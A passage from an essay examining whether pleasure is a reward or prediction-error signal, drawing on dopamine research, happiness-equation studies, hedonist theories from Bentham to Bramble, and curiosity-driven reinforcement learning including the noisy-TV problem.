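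Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine projections in some rats. Those that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of the striatum never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. When the experimenters ran a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats still licked their lips normally. They could also learn to dislike a taste, and a drug that doesn't act through dopamine made them lick their lips more. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without increasing their liking reactions to it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues for them, and that liking depends on something else.

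A rat could in principle lick its lips without feeling anything. Evidence from human patients partly addresses this problem, because people can say how much they like something. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, but Robinson and Berridge report that these patients rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

People can also want something without noticing any pleasure from it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered saline and one that delivered a very small dose of cocaine. The dose had no detectable effect on their heart or circulation, and they said both buttons delivered saline and were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo,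 but would not work for a real placebo.

Here a drug reinforced behaviour in people who reported no pleasure. The sceptic can use Bramble's idea of unnoticed pleasures to say that the cocaine users enjoyed the drug without realising it. That is possible, but the only evidence for it is the pressing. If pressing is enough to prove an unnoticed pleasure, no experiment could separate pleasure from reward, and line 2 would be true only by definition, as it was for muflax.

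Raising dopamine with drugs does not reliably improve mood. Jennifer Liggins and colleagues gave healthy volunteers L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and their mood did not improve (*The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, 2012). Most earlier studies of selective dopamine drugs had the same result. Stimulants such as amphetamine do reliably lift mood, but they also act on other transmitters. Berridge notes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the dopamine surges these drugs cause correlate poorly with how much people like the drug, and better with how much they want more.

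*Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (Sharot, Shiner and colleagues, 2009) reports that people given L-DOPA while they imagined pleasant future events afterwards expected more pleasure from those events. Dopamine and pleasure are not completely separate, because in a gambling experiment a dose of L-DOPA made small wins raise happiness about as much as larger ones. So dopamine may influence pleasure under some conditions, but that does not make them the same thing.

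Edmund Rolls doubts that the distinction between wanting and liking is fundamental. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes specify certain things as goals, and that this makes an animal both work for a goal and feel something on getting it. His account is simple and explains why people mostly want what they like. But even if the two effects share a cause, one can occur without the other, as happened in the rats without dopamine.

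### Equations for happiness

Another group of researchers asks people how they feel while they win and lose money. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The following equation fitted their answers best:

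Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward if the participant chose it, EV is the average payoff of the gamble if she chose the gamble, and RPE is the prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its average payoff. The weights w show how much each of these counts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of older trials, whereas the discount factor reduces the weight of future rewards. At γ's average value of 0.61, a pound won five trials ago has about 8 per cent of the effect of a pound won now.

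The participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be chance. Recent wins and surprises made them happier, but getting richer did not. The equation accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in each person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game on smartphones, and 18,420 people played it. All three weights were again positive. In 91 of 92 groups of 200 players, the weight on expected value was lower than the weight on prediction error. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one preregistered repeat of the study, which mostly confirmed its results.

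The two weights make it possible to test line 2. Since the error is the outcome R minus the expected value, a gamble contributes

w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV.

The value of w₂ lies between zero and w₃, so happiness follows neither the reward alone nor the error at the outcome alone. If it followed only the reward, w₂ would equal w₃ and the expectation would drop out. If it followed only the error, w₂ would be zero. In one set of estimates w₂ was 0.35 and w₃ was 0.8, so a gamble contributes 0.8R − 0.45EV to happiness. Suppose a player gets nothing from a gamble with even odds. Her happiness falls by 0.45 if she could have won £2 and rises by 0.45 if she could have lost £2, though the reward is the same in both cases.

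A defender of the prediction-error view can point out that the offer of a gamble is also a surprise. If the player expects an average amount b before each trial, the surprise at the offer is EV − b and the surprise at the outcome is R − EV, which add up to R − b. But this again predicts equal weights, unless surprises at offers count for less than surprises at outcomes. The defender could add that assumption, but it does not follow from the simple identity.

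Expectation also affected happiness when players did not learn the outcome. In a version of the game with 21 people, half the gambles ended with only a message that the outcome had been added to the total. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff still made the players happier.

The brain scans gave the sceptic only limited support. Activity in the ventral striatum during the choices and outcomes predicted later happiness ratings, but Rutledge and colleagues could not show that those events affected happiness through this activity. While participants were considering how happy they were, their answers were related to activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum.

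In all these gambles, a larger prize was also a larger error. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the two. Their 75 participants bet on races between two cars. One car won 80 per cent of the time, and the players had to learn which. Each car also carried a visible prize that was unrelated to its chance of winning. Players could be surprised by whether their car won and by how many points they got. Only the surprise about winning helped them learn which car won more often.

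When the better car stayed the same, surprise about winning explained 50 per cent of the variation in happiness, and surprise about points explained 38 per cent. When the better car changed every 20 races, the figures were 44 and 39 per cent. The players cared about points when choosing, and often bet on the less likely car because it carried a bigger prize. The results show that people can pursue something whose amount has little effect on their mood. But Blain and Rutledge had told the players to collect as many points as possible, so the bets don't show what they would have chosen freely.

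The paper's results don't fully support its title. A model that counted only wins and losses, with no role for learning or expectation, explained 57 and 63 per cent of the variation, about the same as the 58 and 62 per cent for Blain and Rutledge's preferred model. The players may have been happy simply because they won. Blain and Rutledge also expect happiness to follow the size of rewards in a task where people have to learn about size. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, happiness did follow recent rewards, although rewards explained only about a quarter of the variation. What makes people happy in these games seems to depend on what they are trying to do.

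In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define pleasure as reward and happiness as the prediction error δ. For example, a woman on a plane gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her estimate of future reward falls sharply, so by their definition she has a pleasure and is unhappy. They also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out.

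Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the smartphone data, after removing 762 of the 18,420 people because their ratings never changed. For the rest, the average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56 for prediction error, 0.60 for the equation of Rutledge and colleagues, and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is the sum of rewards, with older ones counting for less. The prediction-error model also reached 0.60 when Daswani and Leike allowed for losses hurting more than gains please. They call the comparison inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to zero, and when people expect a reward of zero, the prediction error equals the reward. The reward model's good fit doesn't contradict the finding about earnings, since that model also gives most weight to the last few trials.

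### Which identity claim survives

The claim that pleasure is a prediction error is the easiest to reject. If it were true, nobody could enjoy something exactly as good as they expected, and Ruth would get nothing from a record she knows by heart. A defender could reply that she forgets a little between hearings, or that the music sets up and breaks expectations from bar to bar, but would still have to explain why rats with almost no dopamine, and so without the brain's best-known error signal, still liked sugar.

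Identifying pleasure with the reward received is more promising. A brain that computes errors by subtracting expected reward from received reward needs a signal for the reward received, and the system behind the rats' lip-licking might supply it. The low-dose cocaine would then not be a counterexample, since a drug could act directly on the error signal and leave the reward, and therefore the pleasure, unchanged. No experiment described here rules this out. But it would be an awkward way for the sceptic to be right, because the signal that made animals and people press levers might not be the one that feels good.

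Treating pleasure as reward also raises a problem about where zero lies. Daswani and Leike note that adding the same amount to every reward does not change the learning problem. In a task that never ends, a learner whose rewards are always −3 or −1 will come to make the same choices as one whose rewards are 2 or 4. Yet if pleasure is reward, the first learner is always in pain and the second always feels pleasure. The sceptic can answer that brains have a real zero, perhaps a resting rate of firing. But then something other than the signal's role as a reward makes it pleasant, and reinforcement learning no longer supports the claim that pleasure is reward.

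Pleasure is not an estimate of future reward either, since Ruth can enjoy the last spoonful of a dessert when she expects nothing good to follow. The evidence better fits a looser claim, that pleasure, or at least momentary happiness, represents how well things are going for a person, given what she expected and what she is trying to do. This would explain why winning a race mattered more than the size of the prize, and why a good gamble cheered people up before they knew the result. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* makes a related proposal, that moods build up from a run of unexpected outcomes. The evidence for the looser claim comes mostly from small bets, and a person's rating of her happiness may not measure the pleasure of a single sip or chord.

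If that claim is true, pleasure is a kind of signal, so the sceptic is partly right. But the signal is about Ruth's travels, friends and playing, and he still has to show that she wants the signal more than she wants those things to go well.

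## What hedonists say about new and repeated pleasures

According to line 3 of the charge, Ruth aims at frequent, strong reward signals. Even if pleasure were a reward signal, line 3 would be true of her only if she valued pleasures for their frequency and strength. Hedonists about well-being disagree about whether those are what make pleasures good. Bentham counts every repetition of a pleasure in full, whereas Bramble thinks a pleasure with nothing new in it has no value in itself.

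### Bentham's sum

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham advised anyone valuing a pleasure by itself to consider its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Certainty and nearness matter only while the pleasure is still ahead. For a life that is over, that leaves intensity and duration, and the natural way to combine them is to multiply and add:

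value of a life = sum of (intensity × duration) over its pleasures − sum of (intensity × duration) over its pains

Bentham's sum of pleasures doesn't depend on whether the person has had a pleasure before. His catalogue of pleasures includes those of novelty, which come from satisfying curiosity with new objects, but an hour of them counts the same as an hour of equally intense pleasure from lying in the sun. So his followers have a reason to look for new pleasures only if these are more intense than the old ones or stop the old ones from fading.

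Psychologists call this fading of pleasure hedonic adaptation. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had won nothing. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference that could be due to chance. The winners took less pleasure in ordinary things such as breakfast or a chat with a friend, rating them at 3.33 against the others' 3.82. The study was small and questioned each person only once. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for over a decade, with a smaller effect on happiness.

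Evidence about food is closer to Ruth's case, because a meal repeats the same pleasure many times. Barbara Rolls and colleagues reported in *Variety in a Meal Enhances Food Intake in Man* (1981) that people ate a third more when they were offered four sandwich fillings instead of one. This doesn't prove that they enjoyed the meal more, but in related experiments people also rated a food's taste lower after eating it, while their ratings of other foods changed much less.

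Suppose the first serving of a dish gives a pleasure of 10, and each further serving gives a tenth less than the one before. Ten servings of one dish add up to about 65, while five servings each of two such dishes add up to about 82, so a follower of Bentham should vary her meals. If a pill stopped the fading, ten servings would add up to 100 either way, and she would have no reason to vary them. Even without the pill, she might not need new dishes, because appetite for a familiar food usually returns after a rest. Adaptation gives her a reason to rotate a few favourites, but Ruth does far more than that. If Ruth is a follower of Bentham, the sceptic is right that with a machine that kept the signal strong, she would not need new pleasures.

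### The oyster and the pigsty

Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which is long, successful and full of enjoyment. The other is the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest and simplest pleasure. The soul asks for Haydn's life, then hears that the oyster can live as long as the soul likes, even for millions of years. Van der Deijl notes in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (2018) that the comparison goes back to Plato's dialogue *Philebus*.

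On Bentham's sum, the oyster has the better life if it lives long enough. If Haydn had 100 units of pleasure in each of his 77 years, his total is 7,700. An oyster with a hundredth of a unit a year overtakes him after 770,000 years. Most people would still choose to be Haydn. A defender of the sum can say that nobody can picture 770,000 years, so people's reactions to the case are weak evidence.

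Fred Feldman's example of Porky avoids this difficulty because Porky's life has an ordinary length. Porky is a man who spends all his time in a pigsty, having sex with the pigs and enjoying it enormously. He has no friends and knows nothing of interest, but he is never ill, lonely or bored. His life may contain more pleasure than most, yet it doesn't seem a very good life for him. Heathwood suggests that people confuse how well Porky is doing with how much dignity, virtue or achievement his life has. Disgust may also play a part. But the two examples together are better evidence against judging a life by its sum of pleasure than either alone, because disgust can't explain the preference for Haydn's life over the oyster's, and the difficulty of imagining vast stretches of time can't explain the reaction to Porky.

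Crisp answers that the oyster's life becomes more enjoyable as it goes on, but perhaps never as enjoyable as Haydn's. Van der Deijl finds this confusing. If pleasure is a feature of feelings, and the oyster feels the same every year, then it must get the same amount of pleasure each year, and those equal amounts eventually add up to more than any fixed total.

Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind than others. By his test, one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. No number of years of an oyster's pleasure could then outweigh an evening of Haydn's music. G. E. Moore objected that anyone who counts quality as well as pleasure has admitted that something besides pleasure is good. Guy Fletcher sees no contradiction in Mill's position but, as van der Deijl replies, a hedonist still has to explain, in terms of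 pleasure alone, why one kind is better. Jonathan Riley avoids the problem by interpreting Mill as saying that higher pleasures are infinitely greater in quantity, but then reading poetry would have to feel infinitely better than sex. In any case, Mill's distinction gives Ruth no reason to look for anything new, since a man who got a higher pleasure from rereading the same sonnet every day would lack nothing by Mill's test.

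### Counting kinds of pleasure

Bramble includes novelty in his account of well-being. He thinks two things are wrong with Porky's life. The first is that bodily pleasures are less pleasurable than they seem. They usually have a definite place in the body, begin suddenly and last when people pay attention to them, so people notice nearly all of the pleasure in them. The pleasures of love, learning and art spread through a whole experience, build up slowly and require attention to something else, so people may miss much of the pleasure in them.

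Choi, in *Avoiding the Swine*, objects that people often crave sex and drugs more than slower pleasures, which would be odd if sex and drugs felt less good. Bramble could answer by citing research on dopamine, since people can want a drug intensely while liking it little. But he has no measurement of the part of slower pleasures that people don't notice. Bentham could also accept this whole argument and still add up pleasure the same way, and a Porky who lived for ten thousand years would still have the greater total.

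Bramble's other point does change the sum. He holds that purely repeated pleasures, which bring nothing qualitatively new in terms of pleasurableness, add nothing in and of themselves to how well a whole life goes. He also holds that bodily pleasures soon become purely repeated. Critics call the resulting view non-repeatable hedonism. In its final form, one person was better off than another in some respect in her life as a whole if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

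1. She felt some kind of pleasure that the other did not, or felt a kind they both had to a higher degree.
2. The other felt some kind of pain that she did not, or felt a kind they both had to a higher degree.

Neither condition depends on how often or how long anyone felt anything. They also compare lives only "in some respect". If Ruth has known the pleasure of playing the oud and her brother has known the pleasure of raising children, each is better off in one respect, and the conditions don't determine who is better off overall. Bramble says only that, roughly, the best lives contain many kinds of strong pleasure and few kinds of strong pain.

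Heathwood asked Bramble to imagine that Porky moves from farm to farm, tries other animals and adds drugs and equipment, without ever becoming bored. Bramble replied that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures. Likewise, if Ruth's fortieth old town brings her no new pleasure, her travels have added less to her life than you might expect from the number of places she has visited. Her friends probably add more, because Bramble thinks the pleasure of getting to know someone depends on who that person is and changes as the friendship deepens. A great piece of music can also give new pleasures over many years. By Bramble's standard, someone who stays at home with a few friends and one great piece of music could therefore do better than someone who visits forty countries.

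Bramble raises the most obvious objection to his own view, which concerns small daily pleasures. His examples are Mary, who enjoys the same coffee every morning, and his own delight in the scent of a gardenia, which he may have smelt a hundred times before. He answers that many such pleasures are not purely repeated, since Mary may have become a better judge of coffee or be drinking it with a new friend. Even purely repeated pleasures, he adds, can relax her, wake her up, remind her what pleasure is like and keep her going until something new arrives. Choi replies that relaxing someone already affects how she feels and so must benefit her. But Bramble claims only that a benefit has to affect experience, which allows some effects on experience not to be benefits.

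The answer about usefulness works less well near the end of a life. Suppose Mary drinks her usual coffee on the morning she dies. It tastes the same as always, and it can't prepare her for any later pleasure. Bramble has to say that the coffee doesn't benefit her, though most people would be glad she had it.

A follower of Bentham can explain the value of variety more simply, by saying that people need it to avoid boredom. Bramble agrees, but thinks variety is also valuable in another way. He suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that people lose interest in familiar things partly because they dimly recognise that those things have few new pleasures left to offer. Appetite is a counterexample, since a person who has had enough cheese sandwiches at lunch may want one again the next day, when the sandwiches offer no more new pleasures than before. But boredom doesn't explain why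 Porky's life seems to lack something, since Feldman stipulates that Porky is never bored.

### Whether this is still hedonism

Bramble sees no reason why hedonists must value pleasures in proportion to how pleasurable they are. Someone might object that hedonists who don't do this are relying on something other than pleasure. But his definition of hedonism requires only that the same pleasures and pains make for equal well-being. His theory meets this requirement because facts about which pleasures came before are themselves facts about a person's pleasures.

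Van der Deijl accepts that on Bramble's theory only pleasure and pain can affect well-being, but objects that hedonism offers no reason to adopt such a theory. If two pleasures feel exactly alike, he sees nothing in them that would make only one count. In earlier work Bramble had compared the value of pleasures to colourfulness. A small painting in many bright colours is more colourful than a huge one in two drab colours, and adding more of the same paint doesn't make a picture more colourful. Van der Deijl replies that a variety of merely decent dishes may be better for someone than her single favourite, but it isn't more pleasurable.

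Bramble argues in *Passé Pains* that, strictly speaking, a person's well-being depends on whether her life contained a given kind of pleasure or pain at all, so he rejects the idea that one instance counts and its repetition doesn't. If Ruth hears the same tune twice with the same pleasure, he doesn't have to explain why the first hearing mattered more. The philosopher Ben Bradley asked why pleasures should make a life better if they have no value by themselves. Bramble answered in *Replies to Bradley, Rosati, and Visak* (2021) that they affect how the life as a whole felt.

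Bramble's argument gives a hedonist a reason to care about variety, but it doesn't show that quantity is irrelevant. A life with one happy afternoon seems to feel very different as a whole from a life with forty happy years exactly like that afternoon. Bramble needs a further argument that how long a feeling lasts isn't part of how a life feels.

### Two lives compared

The difference between Bentham and Bramble is easier to see with numbers, though they simplify Bramble's view, since he gives no rule for adding up the respects in which a life went well. Suppose that all pleasures last equally long, that there are no pains, and that each kind of pleasure counts once, at the highest strength the person ever felt.

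| | Pleasures | Bentham's sum | Each kind counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 1,000 identical, strength 5 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Life B | 40 different, strength 10 | 400 | 400 |

Bentham's sum scores life A more than twelve times as high as life B, while the other rule scores life B eighty times as high as life A. Doubling the length of life A would double its score on Bentham's sum but leave it at 5 on the other rule. For the same reason, an oyster's life could never score as high as Haydn's on the other rule, however long the oyster lived.

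The sceptic might hope that he can still describe a follower of Bramble as maximising reward, and he can. The reward at each moment is the amount by which the present pleasure exceeds the best earlier pleasure of the same kind:

r = max(0, s − m)

Here s is the strength of the present pleasure, and m is the highest strength the person has felt before from that kind of pleasure, or 0 if the kind is new. If Ruth hears a tune four times with pleasures of strength 4, 6, 5 and 9, the rewards are 4, 2, 0 and 3. They add up to 9, the strength of her greatest pleasure from the tune. The rewards for any kind of pleasure likewise add up to the highest strength the person reaches in it. Life A therefore has one reward of 5 followed by 999 rewards of 0, while life B has forty rewards of 10.

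Like the reward for visiting new rooms, this one depends on a record of the past. It also requires a discount factor of 1, because Bramble doesn't think that an early pleasure is worth more than a late one. Under these conditions, a person who lived by his theory would still be trying to maximise total reward. She would not be aiming for frequent pleasures, since having a pleasure more often adds nothing to the total. A pleasure's strength would matter only when it exceeded an earlier peak.

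But the reward r differs from the pleasure itself. At her five-hundredth identical coffee, Mary has a pleasure of strength 5 and receives a reward of 0. If the sceptic insists on line 2, that pleasure is the reward signal, then a person who follows Bramble is not maximising that signal, because she would often give up a stronger pleasure for a weaker new one. The reward r also differs from a prediction error, though both shrink with repetition. A familiar pleasure that comes as a surprise produces a positive error, but r stays at 0 unless the pleasure is stronger than ever before.

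The result also depends on how finely we divide pleasures into kinds. Choi objects that Bramble never says how many kinds of pleasure a source must provide to count as diverse, and nobody can count the kinds without first deciding how different two pleasures must be to count as separate kinds. If the slightest difference made a new kind, a thousand coffees that each tasted a little different would count as a thousand kinds, and the second rule would again give 5,000. If only broad differences mattered, all of Ruth's towns might count as one kind and all her friendships as another. Bramble could let pleasures count by degrees, so that one that differed slightly from earlier pleasures would add slightly to the total. That would make the theory less arbitrary, but it would require a measure of how alike two pleasures are, which nobody has.

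### Eternal pleasure and eternal suffering

Bramble's view faces its most serious difficulty over pain. Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, pose a dilemma for any theory that gives purely repeated pleasures no value. In steps, it is this:

1. Either repetition cancels only the value of pleasures, or it cancels the badness of pains too.
2. If it cancels only the value of pleasures, then pleasures and pains affect well-being in implausibly different ways, and the theory makes implausible claims about how to maximise well-being.
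3. If it cancels the badness of pains too, then a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering.
4. Neither result is acceptable.
5. So hedonists should not say that purely repeated pleasures add nothing.

An example shows why premise 2 is plausible. A man has the same slight headache every morning and the same wonderful dinner every evening. If the headaches count each time and the dinners don't, every further day makes his life worse, and he would be better off sleeping through the rest of it. That conclusion is strange, because his days are mostly delightful.

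Bramble's two conditions apply to pain exactly as they apply to pleasure, so premise 3 is the one he has to address. Suppose two immortal women have each felt one kind of pleasure and one kind of pain, both at strength 5. One then feels only that pleasure for ever, and the other only that pain. Both have felt the same kinds of pleasure and pain at the same peak strength, so by Bramble's conditions neither is better off in any respect.

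Bramble can't easily avoid this objection by saying that immortals have no lifetime well-being. In his 2021 replies, he allows that an immortal whose life kept changing for ever might be beyond benefit and harm. But he adds that an endless life that comes to repeat itself could count as having ended in the relevant sense, and would then have a lifetime well-being. The two women's lives repeat in this way.

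In *Passé Pains*, Bramble accepts that purely repeated pains do no harm in themselves, though he doesn't mention Timmerman and Pereira. He tries to make this believable with examples. Seasoned travellers stop minding turbulence, though it is as uncomfortable as ever. Some people enjoy the burn of chilli, and some patients with a condition called asymbolia report pain but laugh when a doctor pricks them. Bramble thinks such people recognise, at least dimly, that these pains have become "just more of the same". Gwen Bradford instead suggests that a welcoming attitude cancels the badness of the pain. Bramble objects that not minding would then be a mistaken response to something bad, whereas in many of these cases it seems sensible.

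These examples are mild, chosen, or poorly understood. A traveller may stop minding turbulence because she has learnt that it seldom hurts anyone. But people who get severe migraines usually still mind them after the hundredth attack, and few of us would tell them they had failed to notice something.

Bramble replies that when people imagine long suffering, they usually imagine it getting worse, by bringing despair or a deeper kind of boredom. Those would be new pains, so he can count them. He suspects that this is what happens to animals on factory farms. He also points out that familiar pains can do harm indirectly, by interrupting work or spoiling other pleasures. Together, these points may be enough to explain why long suffering is terrible for almost everyone. But Timmerman and Pereira need only one possible pair of lives in which nothing changes for their objection, and the two immortals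 are such a pair. Bramble has to say that people who imagine the suffering as strictly unchanging should no longer find it worse than pleasure.

The problem also arises in ordinary lives. Suppose a dying man will spend his last hour in a pain he has often felt before, no stronger than usual, unless he is given morphine. The pain would bring no new despair and would not spoil anything else, because he could do nothing else in that hour anyway. Bramble's conditions imply that the morphine would not make his life go any better, which is harder to believe than the claim about Mary's last coffee.

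Bramble could avoid all these results by giving up the rule about repetition, but, as Timmerman and Pereira point out, he would then lose what is distinctive about his theory and much of his answer to the problem of Porky. A hedonist could instead say that each repetition counts for less than the one before but never for nothing. If the second pleasure of a kind counted half as much as the first, the third a quarter, and so on, life A would score almost 10 instead of 5, and life B would still score much higher. Mary's last coffee would be worth something, though very little. The same rule for pain would make eternal suffering worse than eternal pleasure, but only by a small finite amount, so the hedonist would have answered the objection as stated but not the broader worry behind it.

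### Goods in experience other than pleasure

Van der Deijl concludes that hedonists misidentify what makes variety valuable. He accepts for the sake of argument that only what affects a person's experience can make her life go better or worse. Bramble infers hedonism from this claim, taking for granted that only pleasure and pain matter in experiences. Van der Deijl thinks experiences contain other goods as well.

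Van der Deijl first has to rule out defining "pleasure" as valuable experience, which would make pleasure the only good in experience by definition. He uses an example from Aaron Smuts, who watched a scene in Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* where a man shows his devastated wife a picture of his lover. Smuts wanted to be having the experience of watching it, but would not call it pleasurable. Someone who chooses Bergman over a cheerful film seems to give up some pleasure for something beautiful and moving. If every valuable experience were a pleasure, they would only be exchanging one pleasure for another. Van der Deijl concludes that pleasure is a matter of how good a feeling is, and that an experience also has other features, such as beauty or a sense of understanding.

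Van der Deijl's other evidence is what people miss in lives that are pleasant enough. Some people with Alzheimer's disease seem stuck in a joyful mood and may feel more pleasure than many healthy people, but they have lost the ability to connect their experiences and understand them. A lonely person need not be miserable but lacks the experience of other people's compassion. He counts the novelty of an experience as a good in addition to the pleasure it brings.

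Antti Kauppinen objected to such lists because a new experience doesn't clearly benefit someone who doesn't enjoy it at all. Van der Deijl responds that the other goods count only if the experience also contains some pleasure. On his theory, the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well off a person is up to a certain level, above which the other goods add more and more. Porky and the oyster can reach that level, but only Haydn, with his music, family and friends, can rise above it. A hedonist may reply that compassion and beauty are good only because they reliably bring pleasure. Van der Deijl answers that this doesn't account for cases where having them means having less pleasure, and that a simple theory is no improvement if it gets those cases wrong.

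The added goods explain why Haydn's life is better than an oyster's of the same length, but not why the total value of the oyster's pleasure stops growing. If each year of faint pleasure kept its value, enough years would still outweigh any finite amount of beauty and friendship. Van der Deijl's theory prevents this by setting an upper limit on the value of the oyster's pleasure, but he doesn't say why there should be one. He had asked Bramble why the same pleasure should be worth less to someone who has already had plenty of it, and he needs to answer that question too.

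If van der Deijl is right, Ruth might be better off with her friends even if she could have got the same pleasure elsewhere, because of the compassion she experiences among them. A reward signal that recorded only her pleasure would leave out that difference.

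## Theories that define fun as a reward for learning

Some computer scientists agree with the sceptic that fun is a reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) defines fun as the reward a learner gets for improving its model of the world. He has worked since 1990 on programs that use this reward, and he thinks it also drives babies, physicists, painters and comedians. If he is right, Ruth enjoys a new tune because she is learning something from it, and her enjoyment is a reward signal.

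### Fun as saved bits

Schmidhuber measures learning by data compression. A regular record takes fewer bits to store than an irregular one, because a short rule can replace part of it. Anyone who knows Newton's law of gravity, for example, can store observations of falling apples as the law plus some small deviations from it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a learner that works like this:

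1. It stores everything it observes and does.
2. A compressor looks for regularities in this record and rewrites it in fewer bits.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, the learner receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.
4. A separate controller, which is a reinforcement-learning program, works out which actions lead to such rewards and chooses those it expects to bring the most in future.

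The reward is

r = C(old compressor, record) − C(new compressor, record)

where C is the number of bits that a compressor needs for the record. Suppose Ruth's memory of a new tune takes up 1,000 bits. On the third hearing she notices that one phrase keeps coming back. She now has to store the phrase only once, and the record shrinks to 700 bits.

| What she hears | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
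|---|---|---|---|
| New tune, pattern found | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Radio static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tune she already knows | 700 | 700 | 0 |

Ruth gets no reward from static because it has no pattern to find, and none from the familiar tune because she has already found its pattern. Both compressors have to encode the same record. Otherwise Ruth could switch from the 1,000-bit tune to one that takes 200 bits and get a reward of 800 without learning anything.

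If she keeps finding patterns in the same tune, her total reward is the length of the record at the start minus its length at the end. Savings of 300, 150 and 50 bits would leave a record of 500 bits and give her a total reward of 500. One tune can therefore never give her more than its original 1,000 bits, however often she plays it. Forgetting the pattern and relearning it wouldn't raise the total, because the formula would subtract 300 when she forgot it. To have more fun, she needs new material or a pattern she has missed in the old.

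For Schmidhuber, something is beautiful to a person if she can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits she needs is falling. A song she has just heard ten times may still be beautiful, but it bores her. A song in a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality also bores her if she can't find any order in it. The best song to hear next contains a new pattern but is familiar enough for her to find it. The best choice depends on the listener, and Schmidhuber remarks that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schoenberg more than other people do. Similarly, the digits of π look random to someone who only counts how often each digit occurs, although a short program can generate all of them.

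Schmidhuber's evidence about people is mostly anecdotal. When he learnt to juggle three balls, he saw himself in the mirror grinning whenever he made progress, and he later saw his small daughter grin the same way when she first stood up. He also limits the theory to rewards that come from learning. A hot bath on a cold day pleases people because it warms them, and a song may please someone because it reminds her of her first kiss. He classes both as external rewards, which he adds to the reward for learning. So even if he is right, line 2 of the charge would hold only for fun, not for every pleasure.

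### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

People who say that Ruth likes "new things" could mean that she seeks novelty, surprise or learning progress. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, call something novel if a person has not met it before, which she can tell only by searching her memory. Something is surprising if it conflicts with what she expected. Learning progress is the improvement in her model of the world. These often come together, but each can occur without the others:

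- Ruth has never been to Riga, but she booked the flight herself and has studied the map. Walking out of the station there is novel without being surprising.
- A coin that she has tossed a thousand times comes up heads. She could not have predicted this, so it surprises her slightly, but heads are nothing new and she learns nothing about the coin.
- She has played two tunes for years, and one evening she realises that one is the other played backwards. She has heard no new notes, but she can now store both tunes in little more space than one of them took.

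A person who wanted only novelty would keep travelling, while one who wanted only surprise could stay at home and toss coins. Researchers who build curious programs learned from experiments how much this choice of reward matters.

### The noisy TV

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained programs in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for surprise. Before each step, the program predicted what it would observe next. If p was the probability it had given to what actually happened, its reward was −log p, which is large when p is small. (In practice the researchers used the squared size of the error.)

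The programs often played well, although they weren't rewarded for their scores. One version scored higher than random play in three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on, so a program that seeks surprise keeps hitting them. It also avoids losing, because losing returns it to the same complete wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because designers make games to keep curious people playing.

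Randomness is a problem for theories that reward surprise. Heads and tails each have a probability of one half on a fair coin, so an agent earns 1 bit of reward for every toss, even if it knows everything about the coin. If it watches a screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, it earns 200 bits for every picture, however many it has already seen. An agent rewarded for surprise should therefore prefer the screen to almost anything it could learn about. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent a button that changed the channel at random. The agent also received a reward for reaching the farthest room. The television slowed its learning drastically, but in very long runs some agents did learn to reach the room every time.

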